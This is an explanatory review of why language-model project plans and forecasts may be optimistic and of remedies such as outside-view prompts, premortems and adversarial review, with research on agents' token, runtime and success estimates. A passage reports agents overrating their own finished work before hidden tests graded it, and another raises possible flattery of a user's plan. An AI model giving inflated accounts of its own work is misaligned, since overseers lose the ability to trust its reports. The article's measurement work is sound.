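# Outside-view prompts, premortems and adversarial review as remedies for optimistic language model plans

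## What makes a plan optimistic, and what are the proposed remedies?

A project plan, schedule or budget written by a language model is optimistic when it underestimates the time or cost, or overestimates the chance of success. People try to correct this by adding instructions to the request. They ask the model how similar projects turned out, tell it to imagine that the plan has already failed, have it criticise its own draft, or ask a reviewer to find faults. Many of these ideas come from psychology, where researchers have studied over-optimistic planning since the 1970s.

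In an invented example, a dental clinic wants to move 12,000 patient records from an old database into a new booking system, and the office manager asks an assistant for a plan. The assistant returns six one-week steps: export the records, clean them, load them, test the system, train the staff, and switch over. It estimates a cost of $18,000 and a 90% chance of finishing on time.

Suppose the clinic finishes after eleven weeks and spends $26,000. The time estimate was then too low by a factor of about 1.8, and the cost estimate by a factor of about 1.4. The 90% is harder to judge. A forecaster who says 90% should be wrong one time in ten, so a single late project proves little, and only a record across many plans can show that the stated chances were too high. The percentage is also ambiguous unless someone defines success in advance, which here means having the new system in use by the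 end of week six.

### The planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, described the human form of this mistake, which they called the planning fallacy. Later writers usually cite their 1979 paper of the same title. Their examples included scientists and writers, who underestimate how long a project will take even after a long history of missed schedules. Wishful thinking explains some of this, but the error often appears even when planners are penalized for underestimating, so Kahneman and Tversky looked for a cause in the information people use.

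They separated facts about the case at hand from facts about how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the first kind includes the author, style and plot, and the second includes the sales figures of other novels. Estimating from the details of the case is now called taking the inside view, and estimating from the results of similar past cases is called taking the outside view. The 1977 report uses the terms "internal" and "external" approach. The assistant's six-week schedule takes only the inside view, because it lists the steps and adds up their times. An outside view would start from how long other small clinics took to move their records.

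Adding up the steps gives too low a figure because the chance that at least one thing goes wrong can be large, even when each problem is unlikely. A building, for example, opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike happens and the weather holds. Suppose that each of the six steps in the clinic's plan has a 90% chance of finishing within its allotted week, independently of the others. The chance that all six do so is 0.9 to the sixth power, about 53%. Kahneman and Tversky doubted that adding a safety margin fixes this, because planners start from their original figure and adjust it too little. With the outside view, planners don't have to list possible problems, because they rely on the record of similar projects. Kahneman and Tversky also noted that nobody had yet evaluated their corrective procedures systematically.

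*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) measured the size of the error by asking 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would hand it in. Four students had still not finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished even by that date. Their estimates still correlated at 0.77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer generally did.

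In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while they estimated when they would finish a school assignment. Plans for getting the work done made up 71% of their thoughts, past experience 7%, and possible future obstacles 3%.

The term "planning fallacy" needs care when applied to language models. *Backward planning*, a later paper on predictions of completion time, strictly reserves it for people who underestimate a task even though they realise that similar tasks took longer. It is hard to establish what a language model "realises". "Optimism" is the safer word because anyone can check it against outcomes.

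The other caution is that the direction of the error can depend on whose project it is. When Buehler and colleagues had people predict somebody else's completion time, the predictions were too long. An assistant planning a clinic's migration is arguably closer to that observer than to a student planning their own thesis. So human results can suggest where to look for optimism in a model, but they can't establish that it is there, and measurements on models point in different directions for different kinds of estimate.

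### Four remedies

An outside-view prompt is meant to counter the neglect of past results. For the clinic, it could read: "Before you consider the details, say how long record migrations took at similar small practices, and start from that figure." The reference class is the set of past cases that the planner treats as similar, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class, or the typical value there. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested a prompt of this kind on yes-or-no questions about future events. It told the model to start from the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust for the particular case. A full outside-view procedure also requires deciding which past cases belong in the class and how far to move from the base rate.

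In a premortem, the planner assumes that the plan has already failed and explains why, as in the prompt "It is three months from now and the migration has gone badly wrong; explain how it happened." This is meant to correct planners' tendency to think too little about obstacles, which made up only 3% of their thoughts in the think-aloud experiment. A premortem is still an inside view, because it deals almost entirely with how a particular plan might fail, which Kahneman and Tversky's external approach does not try to work out. It may reveal a missing step, such as a week for merging duplicate records, but it does not show how much time to add for problems that nobody thought of.

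In intrinsic self-critique, the model reviews its own output without any outside information. An example prompt is "Reread the schedule you have just written, list its weakest assumptions and correct the dates." The review is meant to catch slips in the first draft, such as a forgotten approval or two tasks in the same week that need the same person. The objection is that a model that misjudges how long it takes to clean 12,000 records will misjudge it again in the review.

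An adversarial review tells the reviewer to find faults rather than confirm that the work is sound, with a prompt such as: "Find the reasons why this schedule will slip, report them, and then give the probability that it holds." It is meant to counter a reviewer's habit of looking for confirmation. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied this on 100 coding tasks, comparing reviewers that simply judged whether a proposed code change was correct with reviewers told to look for bugs before judging. The ordinary reviewers tended to note a change's good points and rarely tried to break it. Both kinds ran on the same underlying model as the program that wrote the change, so the set-up closely resembles self-critique. But the reviewers could also open the surrounding files, which gave them evidence that a model rereading its own schedule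 lacks.

Premortems and adversarial reviews share a weakness. A model that has to give reasons for failure will usually produce some, whether the plan is good or bad. If it then lowers its estimates, the change may have little to do with the plan.

### Why an assistant's plans might be optimistic

There are three suggested causes, and all of them are hypotheses.

One possible explanation for optimistic plans is that training rewards pleasing answers. Developers adjust assistants using people's ratings. Raters judge a schedule long before anyone knows when the project will end, so if they prefer a short, confident schedule to a long, doubtful one, training rewards the short one. This is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing the same model before and after that stage of training, on plans with known outcomes.

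Another possible explanation is the text models learn from. People write proposals and schedules before the work begins, when they tend to be optimistic. Some of this optimism is deliberate. Buehler and colleagues note that backers of government projects may understate costs and times to win political approval. Their best-known example is the Sydney Opera House, which was estimated in 1957 to open in early 1963 at a cost of $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 at $102 million. A model that had seen only the 1957 figures would learn an estimate that was far too low. But people have also written a great deal about the overrun, so it isn't obvious whether the text makes models more or less optimistic on balance.

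The remaining hypothesis is that models apply human durations to machine work. Some evidence bears on this, and it points away from optimism. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) argues that models learn human task durations from their training text but have no access to their own speed. In its tests, GPT-5 and GPT-4o overestimated their own working time on short tasks, often giving minutes for work that took seconds. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found that newer agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) also overestimated their working time across 222 tasks, including coding, computer use and research.

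A preliminary experiment also varied whose time the models were asked to estimate. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave estimates about four times longer for a skilled human professional than for itself, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave estimates about three times longer. The models evidently do not just repeat a human figure when asked about themselves, although a human figure may still influence their answers. Neither paper isolates the cause.

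If human durations do influence a model's estimates, they would make its plans for machine work too slow. Optimism could come from the opposite mistake, applying machine speeds to steps that depend on people. The clinic's receptionists need their training week however quickly a model can write the manual. This is also a guess, but it is a good reason to state in the request who will do each step.

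### Calibration, discrimination and the uniform shift

To find out whether a remedy works, researchers need to score estimates against outcomes, and for probabilities of success they check two separate properties.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 70 in 100 tasks that a reviewer rates at 70% should succeed. A common measure is expected calibration error (ECE), where lower is better. It groups the estimates by size, takes the gap in each group between the average estimate and the actual success rate, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

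Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher probabilities than failures. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly picked success received a higher probability than a randomly picked failure, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

The Brier score mixes the two properties. It is the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome:

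BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability stated for task i, oᵢ is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, and N is the number of tasks. Lower is better here as well.

Suppose a reviewer gives each of 100 plans a 70% chance of success, and 30 succeed. Each success adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each failure adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, for a Brier score of (30 × 0.09 + 70 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.37. If the reviewer is told to be more careful and gives every plan 40% instead, each success adds 0.36 and each failure adds 0.16, so the score improves to 0.22. The reviewer still cannot tell good plans from bad, because every plan gets the same estimate. A change like this, which lowers all estimates alike without adding information about which plans will fail, is a uniform shift.

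By comparison, a reviewer with some insight might sort the same tasks into 40 promising ones, of which 24 succeed, and 60 doubtful ones, of which 6 succeed.

| Reviewer's estimates | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every task | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 40% for every task | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 90% for promising tasks, 40% for doubtful ones | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| 60% for promising tasks, 10% for doubtful ones | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

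The reviewer that gives every project either 90% or 40% is badly overconfident, and its Brier score is slightly worse than that of the reviewer that gives every project 40%. A manager with money for only 40 of the 100 projects should still use its estimates, because the 40 projects it rates highest include 24 successes, while 40 picked at random would include about 12. Subtracting 30 points from all of its estimates gives the last row of the table and improves its Brier score substantially. But anyone who knows the overall success rate can do that subtraction by hand, without paying for a second model to read the plan.

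Kaddour and colleagues distinguish a uniform shift from a real gain by comparing how far the bug-hunting instruction lowers the estimate on tasks that failed and on tasks that succeeded. Equal drops mean a uniform shift, while a larger drop on the failures suggests that the reviewer found something.

A schedule can also be shifted uniformly by multiplying every duration by the same factor. Multiplying each thesis student's estimate by 1.64 would have raised the average estimate to the actual average of 55.5 days, but the correlation between estimated and actual times would have stayed at 0.77.

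Buehler and colleagues similarly tried to remove the bias with instructions. Students with a computer assignment to finish predicted 5.5 days on average and took 6.8. A second group, who first recalled how earlier assignments had gone, did hardly better, predicting 5.3 days and taking 6.3. A third group also had to describe how the present assignment could end up finishing at their typical time. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, which eliminated the optimism, but their individual predictions were still off by an average of 1.9 days in either direction, compared with 1.8 for students who had received no such instruction.

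## Are language models' estimates optimistic?

Language models are optimistic about some quantities and pessimistic about others. Agents usually underestimate how many tokens a task will use but overestimate how many minutes it will take. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and providers charge for them. Several agents also overrate their finished work. Almost all of this evidence comes from agents estimating their own runs on puzzles, coding tasks, searches and exam questions, so it bears only indirectly on a plan like the dental clinic's, where people do much of the work.

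### Budgets

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether agents can estimate how much of a budget they still need. It covered five models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B) in four environments. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. In Search-R1, it answers questions that take several searches, and in SWE-bench, it resolves issues from real software projects. In these three, the budget is the agent's own computation, mostly counted in tokens. The fourth environment, Warehouse, simulates a supply chain using real business data. The agent orders and allocates stock over 24 weeks, and its budget covers dollars, weeks and storage space.

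The method, called rollout-replay, has two stages. First the agent does the task with no budget limit, while the researchers record each step and the resources it uses. Then they show the same agent the recording up to a given step, together with the amount used so far, and ask how much more it needs to finish. The agent gives a range or declares the task impossible. The researchers repeat the question for every step but the last and compare each answer with what the rest of the recorded run used. They did not ask during the run because answering also uses tokens, which would be counted with those used for the task.

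Suppose an agent used 2,000 tokens to solve a puzzle, and the researchers replay the run to the point where it had used 800. The correct estimate of the tokens remaining is 1,200. A range of 600 to 900 is too optimistic, and a range of 1,500 to 2,000 is too conservative.

Optimistic misses outnumbered conservative ones in all twenty combinations of model and environment, at every stage of the run. Gemini and Qwen were the most optimistic, while the two Claude models came closest to an even balance. Within an environment, the models that were worse at the task tended to be more optimistic about it. In a pilot on Sokoban and Search-R1, the researchers instead asked for one figure at the start, and all five models again guessed too low more often than too high, so the replay does not seem to cause the optimism.

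A count of misses gives the direction of the error but not its size. The ranges were also unreliable. On successful runs, Gemini's ranges in Warehouse contained the true figure 50% of the time, the best result for any combination, while Qwen's ranges in Search-R1 never did. In Warehouse, Lin and colleagues also compared the agents' estimates with a simple calculation that assumes the average spending per turn so far will continue. The agents were mostly more accurate on storage space, but the calculation was often as good on cost.

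The agents were also slow to predict failure. On runs that eventually failed, they still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after spending 60% of the budget. That share fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to predict their token use before starting. The predictions erred in the same direction, with agents systematically underestimating both the tokens they would read and the tokens they would write. This is useful confirmation, but the two papers share three authors, so they are not fully independent.

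Token use is hard to predict even for a careful forecaster. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) note in *TokenCast* that it can vary more than tenfold between runs of the same task, and that an agent's growing record of its own work makes every later step use more tokens. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record and the agent rereads the whole record each time, it reads 55,000 tokens over ten steps and 210,000 over twenty. An agent that expects ten steps and takes twenty would therefore underestimate the tokens it reads by a factor of nearly four.

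This could explain some of the underestimates that Bai and colleagues found for tokens read, but not the *BAGEN* result, because Lin and colleagues counted only the new tokens at each step.

### Running times

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found the opposite error when they asked agents how long tasks would take. In one session, an agent read a task and answered the question "How long will it take you to complete this task". In a separate session, the same agent did the task with no time limit, while a timer it could not access recorded the duration. The 222 tasks ranged from single exam questions to rebuilding a program from scratch. Each of the three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes.

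| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Average forecast divided by runtime | Typical miss in either direction | Median runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | about 3 | 3.8 times | 6 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 times | 10 minutes |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 times | 13 minutes |

The averages are geometric means, so a forecast of twice the true figure cancels out one of half the true figure. Errors don't cancel out in the typical miss, so Fable 5.1's forecasts could be only 1.3 times too high on average and still miss by a factor of 2.6. Dividing them all by 1.3 would remove the average bias but leave most of the error. Sol's errors were more consistent, so dividing its forecasts by three would help more.

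Some of the misses may not reflect bad judgement. Each agent did each task only once, so an unusually slow or fast run counts as a forecasting error. Running time also depends on the speed of the provider's servers, which the agent cannot know in advance.

To check whether forecasts follow the length of the task, the researchers fitted them to a power of the actual runtime:

forecast ∝ runtime^β

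A β of 1 means that forecasts grow in proportion to runtime, and a β of 0 means that the agent in effect gives the same answer whatever the task. β was 0.89 for Sol and Fable 5.1 and 1.12 for Astra, so these agents did distinguish long tasks from short ones.

Two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, did much worse in a preliminary study where every task was to rebuild a program. Both tended to forecast about an hour and a half whatever the program, with β at 0.19 for GPT-5.5 and 0.24 for Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 predicted 72 minutes on average and took 17.5. Opus 4.8 predicted 99 and took 85, but this was mostly luck, because its usual guess happened to be near its usual runtime. When a run was ten times longer, its forecast rose by a factor of only about 1.7.

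In the same preliminary study, the agents scored their own work from 0 to 100 before hidden tests graded it. Both overrated their work by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.5 was therefore too pessimistic about the time it needed but too optimistic about its results on the same tasks. Kaddour and colleagues also found overconfidence about success on coding tasks.

Models don't always overestimate their results, however. In a later round, Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than ten points, while Sol overrated its own. The researchers asked for these scores in a follow-up message after the work was finished. A reader commenting on *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, an earlier post about the project, suggested that asking such a question may imply that the work was poor. That could partly explain Opus 5's underestimates, although Sol received the same question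 and still scored itself too high.

### Human durations for machine work

The long forecasts fit the hypothesis that models apply human durations to machine work, although the models expected a human professional to need three to four times longer than they would. The wording of the prompts did not cause that gap. In the same experiment of 4,100 sessions, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the answers by only about 10%, and replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" by about 3%.

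On short tasks, the models' time estimates for themselves were no lower than those for people, but on long tasks they were roughly a tenth as long. In an extreme case, Fable 5 predicted that rebuilding the programming tool LuaJIT would take it 480 minutes (one working day) and a human 240,000 minutes (about two working years). So the models do adjust for machine speed, at least on large tasks. They seem to adjust too little on small ones, which fits the preliminary finding that forecasts for short tasks were the most exaggerated.

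The researchers did not time any humans for this comparison, so the human estimates could be too long, too short or about right. Asking for a human schedule may still produce an optimistic one.

Garikaparthi studied shorter work, with 68 tasks that usually took between one and 90 seconds, such as writing a haiku or fixing a small bug. GPT-5 and GPT-4o overestimated their own time, with median estimates of 6.1 and 3.6 times the actual time. Two smaller open models underestimated theirs, with median estimates of 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual time. The study's headline figure, that models overestimate by four to seven times, therefore applies only to GPT-5 and GPT-4o.

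These mixed results make sense if a model's estimates stay roughly in the human range while its actual speed varies, so that they are too long for fast runs and too short for slow ones. When Garikaparthi set GPT-5 to reason more before answering, its median overestimate fell from 7.8 times at the lowest setting to 3.8 at the highest. GPT-5 was not necessarily judging time better, because the extra reasoning also made the tasks take longer. Qwen3-8B, one of the open models, produced three to five times more text with its reasoning mode on, but its estimates did not account for the extra time, and the median fell to 0.59 of the actual duration.

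The direction of the error could also change within one model. GPT-4o worked on six multi-step jobs with tools. Its forecasts were 11 and 15 times too long for the two jobs it finished in about ten seconds, but too short for three of the four that ran for about ten minutes. These are only six runs, but they are a good reason not to assume that models always overestimate their own time.

Garikaparthi also told GPT-5 how wrong one of its earlier estimates had been. GPT-5's average overestimate then fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times, though some of the improvement may be because the tasks after the feedback were different. Individual estimates were still wrong by a factor of two to four. Garikaparthi recommends keeping a log of how long each type of task took and looking durations up there.

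### How the findings can coexist

In the comments on *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, its author described the *BAGEN* paper as reaching "opposite conclusions" about budget estimation. That overstates the conflict, because the same forecast can be too low in tokens and too high in minutes.

Suppose an agent expects to write 20,000 tokens in 15 minutes, or about 22 tokens per second. It actually writes 30,000 tokens at 80 tokens per second, about the speed that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured for Fable 5.1 on exam questions. Ignoring time spent waiting for tools, the run takes just over six minutes. The agent uses 50% more tokens than it expected but finishes in less than half the time, because it underestimated its speed even more than it underestimated the amount of work.

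An agent can finish sooner than it expected and still fail, because it stopped before the work was good enough. GPT-5.5 may have done this on some of its program rebuilds.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The token and runtime studies used different models and tasks. The main *BAGEN* results also come from questions asked partway through a run, while the runtime forecasts were made before the start. To test the explanation directly, researchers could ask the same agent to forecast both tokens and minutes for the same task, then compare both forecasts with the actual totals from a single run.

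The models were still optimistic in Warehouse, where the budget includes dollars and weeks. Those weeks measure time in the simulated business, not how fast the model writes, so an estimate of them resembles the clinic's six-week schedule more than an agent's forecast of its own working minutes does. Warehouse is therefore the best hint in these studies that models may be optimistic about projects in the outside world, although it simulates only one business, with fixed rules and no delays from illness or unsigned contracts.

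### The effect of the conversation

People often say what they hope for before they ask a model for a plan. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) tested whether such messages make models more biased. They gave eight models multiple-choice decisions designed to reveal nine human biases, including the planning fallacy. Each decision came in a neutral version and a version written to bring out the bias, and they scored the models on how their answers to the two differed. They measured this score with no earlier message, after a neutral user message, and after a user message that showed one of the nine biases.

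The planning fallacy was the only bias that became stronger in all eight models when a biased message came first. Messages showing any of the nine biases tended to strengthen it, and even neutral messages generally did. Across the full set of biases, a message showing the bias under test had no more effect than one showing a different bias. A user who removes every hopeful remark from a request may therefore still get a more biased answer than from a bare prompt.

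This result has several limitations. The effects were small, averaging between 0.02 and 0.05 across all nine biases in the six models where they were positive, on a scale where 1 means strong bias. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were also old. The scoring formula in the main text can give negative values, but the researchers compared only the size of the scores, so a larger effect doesn't strictly prove that the answers became more optimistic. None of the decisions concerned a real project, so the study can't show how far a schedule would have slipped.

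### Human projects

None of these studies compares a model's estimates with how long a human project took or what it cost, which is the comparison the clinic's manager would want.

*Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to everyday planning, because software teams use story points to plan their work. But a story point is a team's own rating of how much effort a piece of work needs, so a model that predicts the ratings perfectly will reproduce any optimism in them.

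Human time estimates can be badly wrong even for small jobs. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people on four coding tasks that contractors had labelled as fixes of less than 15 minutes, and the average was 32.9 minutes. The sample is very small, and the contractors had imagined an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code, while the people timed were new to it. Still, scoring a model against the labels would have rewarded it for estimating 15 minutes.

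### Why longer is not always better

An instruction such as "assume that everything will take longer than you think" raises all estimates. This would usually make agents' forecasts of their own running times worse, because between 63% and 83% of the forecasts in the AgentTime runs were already too high. Doubling Sol's forecasts, for example, would increase its average overestimate from about three times the actual time to about six. The same instruction could improve token budgets, where estimates are usually too low.

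A single plan can contain both overestimates and underestimates. Suppose the clinic has an agent clean the patient records while the receptionists learn the new booking system. The agent might allow a week for the cleaning, which takes an afternoon, and a week for the training, which takes two weeks. Adding 50% to every estimate would reserve a week and a half for the cleaning and still leave the training half a week short.

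## How can optimism be measured when the outcome is unknown?

Most plans never produce a clean outcome to score an estimate against. Suppose the dental clinic decides in week three to move only the patients it has seen in the last five years, and finishes in week six. The schedule looks accurate, but it was meant to cover all 12,000 records. If the clinic gives up and keeps its old database, there is no finishing time to compare with the estimate. Leaving such cases out makes planners look better than they were. The thesis study has this problem on a small scale, because its average leaves out the four students who had not finished. Larger projects can take years, and by then the developer may have withdrawn the model that wrote the plan.

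Acting on an estimate can also change the result. If a reviewer gives the clinic's schedule a 30% chance of being met, the manager may hire a technician and finish on time. The 30% then looks too low, although it may have been right for the plan as written. Selection distorts the record too. A manager who picks the cheapest of three proposals is more likely to pick one whose cost is underestimated, so approved plans tend to be more optimistic than plans in general.

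When the outcome is unknown, researchers rely on substitutes: short tasks that a program can grade, finished projects with the result hidden, checks on whether a model's estimates agree with each other, and comparisons of many estimates with past records.

### Short tasks with automatic grading

A coding task can end within minutes, and hidden tests show whether it succeeded. Researchers can also repeat the task, unlike a project, which happens only once. If an agent solves the task in 14 of 20 runs, then 70% was the right probability for it. Short tasks, such as the replayed runs in *BAGEN*, are therefore the best way to measure the size and direction of a forecast's error, and to check whether a different prompt changes it.

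Automatic grading works only for tasks with fixed instructions and a clear end, and projects like the clinic's often have neither. A prompt that succeeds on coding tasks is worth trying on projects, but its effect there may be larger or smaller.

### Finished projects with the result hidden

Another approach is hindcasting, where a model receives the original plan of a finished project and estimates how it will turn out. Organisations have plenty of old plans with known results. The danger is leakage, where information from after the forecast date influences the estimate. For example, a model given the 1957 plans for the Sydney Opera House could give the correct opening year, 1973, by recalling it from training data rather than forecasting it from the plans.

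*Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a US Federal Reserve working paper, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's recall of economic statistics. Without a search tool, the model recalled unemployment in the 2010s with a typical error of 0.07 percentage points, but missed quarterly economic growth by about 1.1 points. The researchers then asked for growth figures and told the model not to use later data. Its errors still tended to track surprises in the next quarter's growth, which suggests that later data leaked into its answers. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, partly because the pattern appeared only after they adjusted for current and earlier growth.

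They also told the model that it was 5pm on a particular day in 2014 or early 2015, and asked for the latest month with published figures for each of 13 statistics. For any one statistic, the model seldom named a month whose figures were still unpublished. But on 20.2% of days, most of its answers about at least one statistic made this mistake. Small errors about dates add up when a forecast depends on many facts, as a project estimate does.

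Telling a model to ignore what it knows only partly works. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. Some questions had resolved before any model's training data ended, and others after all the models' data ended. If the instruction worked fully, the models would do equally well on both groups. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score.

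The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

Across the nine models, the instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, a model would leak less about an obscure clinic's migration than about a famous opera house. Reading the model's reasoning is a poor way to check for leaks, because about 98% of the written reasoning did not refer to forbidden events, yet the gap remained.

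*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) describes a check that needs no new questions. One prompt gives a few economic statistics, states that today is May 15, 2005, forbids the use of knowledge from after May 2002, and asks for the US interest rate a year ahead. A second prompt gives the same statistics but changes today's date to February 15, 2030. A model that obeys the instruction has no information about either date beyond those statistics, so its two forecasts should match.

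The researchers collected 100 forecasts per prompt for 80 real dates. Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 all failed the test on interest rates, inflation and growth. Given the figures for November 2008, they forecast lower values under the real date than under the fake one, mostly because they recognised the start of a recession. DeepSeek's explanations often sounded reasonable and sometimes mentioned no event from the period.

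A model may fail the test without any leakage because it reacts to the date itself. Qwen3's growth forecasts, for example, varied with the month in the prompt. Leaked knowledge could also affect both forecasts equally, and the model would then pass despite the leakage.

Leakage can also change which remedy appears to work. When Li and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning without telling the models to forget anything, forecasts became worse on questions from the training period and better on later ones. Someone who tested only old questions would have rejected a prompt that helps with real forecasting. Leakage might also make an outside-view prompt look better than it is, since a question about similar projects could lead the model to recall the project itself.

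It is safer to use results that are unpublished or that appeared after the model's training data ended. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds. Models were given 1,585 pairs of AI research ideas, each with at least one idea published after the training data ended, and asked which idea had worked better in experiments. GPT-4.1 was right about half the time. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs and with a tool for searching older papers, it reached 77%, and it scored 63.6% on a set of unpublished ideas. However, this test cannot reveal optimism, because a model that expected every idea to succeed could still pick the better one in every pair.

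Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that good test results may not carry over to real forecasting, even without leakage.

### Estimates that should agree with each other

A consistency test doesn't require a known outcome, because if two estimates contradict each other, at least one is wrong. Suppose a plan has ten independent steps that must all succeed. If the model estimates a 95% chance for each step and 90% for the whole plan, the estimates are inconsistent, because ten 95% chances multiply to about 60%.

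The contradiction disappears if the steps are not independent. If they succeed or fail together, perhaps because they depend on the same supplier, the whole plan's chance of success could be as high as 95%. If no two steps ever fail together, it could be as low as 50%. A stricter test is to ask for the chance of each step given that all earlier steps succeeded. The product of those answers must equal the chance given for the whole plan.

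The steps must also be necessary to the project, such as a working export of the records. Meeting every weekly milestone isn't necessary, because the clinic might miss one and catch up later. Its chance of finishing on time can therefore be higher than its chance of meeting every milestone.

Adding up durations needs similar care, because medians don't generally sum. Suppose each of the clinic's six steps takes one week 70% of the time and three weeks otherwise, independently of the others. The median is one week for each step but ten weeks for the project, and the chance of finishing in six weeks is 12%. A model's estimates of one week for each step and ten weeks for the project would therefore be consistent. Average durations do add up, to 9.6 weeks here, so a researcher who wants to compare a total with its parts should ask for averages.

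In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten such tests to questions about world events. One resembles the test for a plan. It compares the probability that three events all happen with the product of the first event's probability, the second's given the first, and the third's given both. OpenAI's o1-mini failed this test in 30% of cases built from forecasting sites and 54% of cases built from news articles. A case counted as a failure if the contradiction was at least about as serious as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%.

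Forecasters with fewer contradictions on this test also tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.75 on the two sets of questions. Other tests were less informative. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, the correlation was 0.60 on one set and −0.36 on the other. The study covered few forecasters, and stronger models may be better at both forecasting and avoiding contradictions. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes earlier work in which training a model on forecasting outcomes also reduced its contradictions without targeting them.

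A consistent model can still be optimistic. If a model gives each of ten independent steps a 99% chance of success and the whole plan 90%, it passes a consistency test even if only 60% of such plans succeed. Paleka and Sudhir's team point out that a forecaster that always answers 50% also passes several of their tests.

Forcing estimates to agree does not reliably make them more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, used a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news. When a language model without special training reconciled related forecasts, the contradictions disappeared but the Brier score became 4% worse. A model trained for the job improved the score by 9.3% and removed most of the contradictions, but its training used real outcomes, which a planner without a track record does not have.

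Consistency tests are still useful for finding side effects of a prompt. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked language models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They measured contradictions by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave two neighbouring ranges 40% and 38.3%, but gave the two combined 81.7% instead of 78.3%.

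Showing the model how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced the contradictions among its estimates. Telling it to count those frequencies itself, start from them and then use its judgement considerably increased the contradictions. That instruction resembles an outside-view prompt, so the result suggests that such prompts can make related estimates disagree. It does not show that the forecasts became less accurate.

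Each question in these tests should be asked in a separate session, because the contradictions almost vanished when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock in one prompt. A manager who just wants a coherent plan can instead ask for the parts and the whole in one prompt.

In a related test, a researcher gives a model the same schedule twice, once as "my plan" and once as "a plan that a stranger posted", and compares the two probabilities it gives. They should match, because the same people would do the same work. A model's estimates of its own time and a human's should not match, because the correct answers differ.

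A higher probability for the user's own plan would suggest flattery, but it would not show which probability is more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar tried something similar by adding a note in which the requester said they felt "really optimistic" about the stock. Among the seven notes they tested, it caused one of the largest increases in contradictions. They did not report whether it raised the probabilities, which a test for flattery would need to show.

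### Comparing many estimates with past records

One estimate below the median of its reference class doesn't show optimism, because about half of past projects also took less time than the median. A large group of estimates provides better evidence. Suppose an assistant schedules 100 record migrations, and 80 of its estimates are below the median time that similar migrations took. The estimates are probably optimistic as a group, unless these migrations are easier than the past ones. They might involve fewer records or better software, so the researcher should compare the projects before concluding that the assistant was optimistic.

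Most estimates can also fall below the past median without optimism if the forecaster can tell which projects will run long. Suppose 80 of 100 past migrations took between 6 and 12 weeks, spread evenly, and the other 20 took about 30. The median is just under 10 weeks. A forecaster who can recognise the troubled projects in a similar new group would estimate 9 weeks for the 80 ordinary ones and 30 for the rest, so 80% of the estimates would fall below the median. Comparing averages avoids mistaking this for optimism, since both the estimates and the past durations average 13.2 weeks.

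If the records leave out abandoned projects, the reference class may look easier than it was, and some of the plan's optimism may go undetected.

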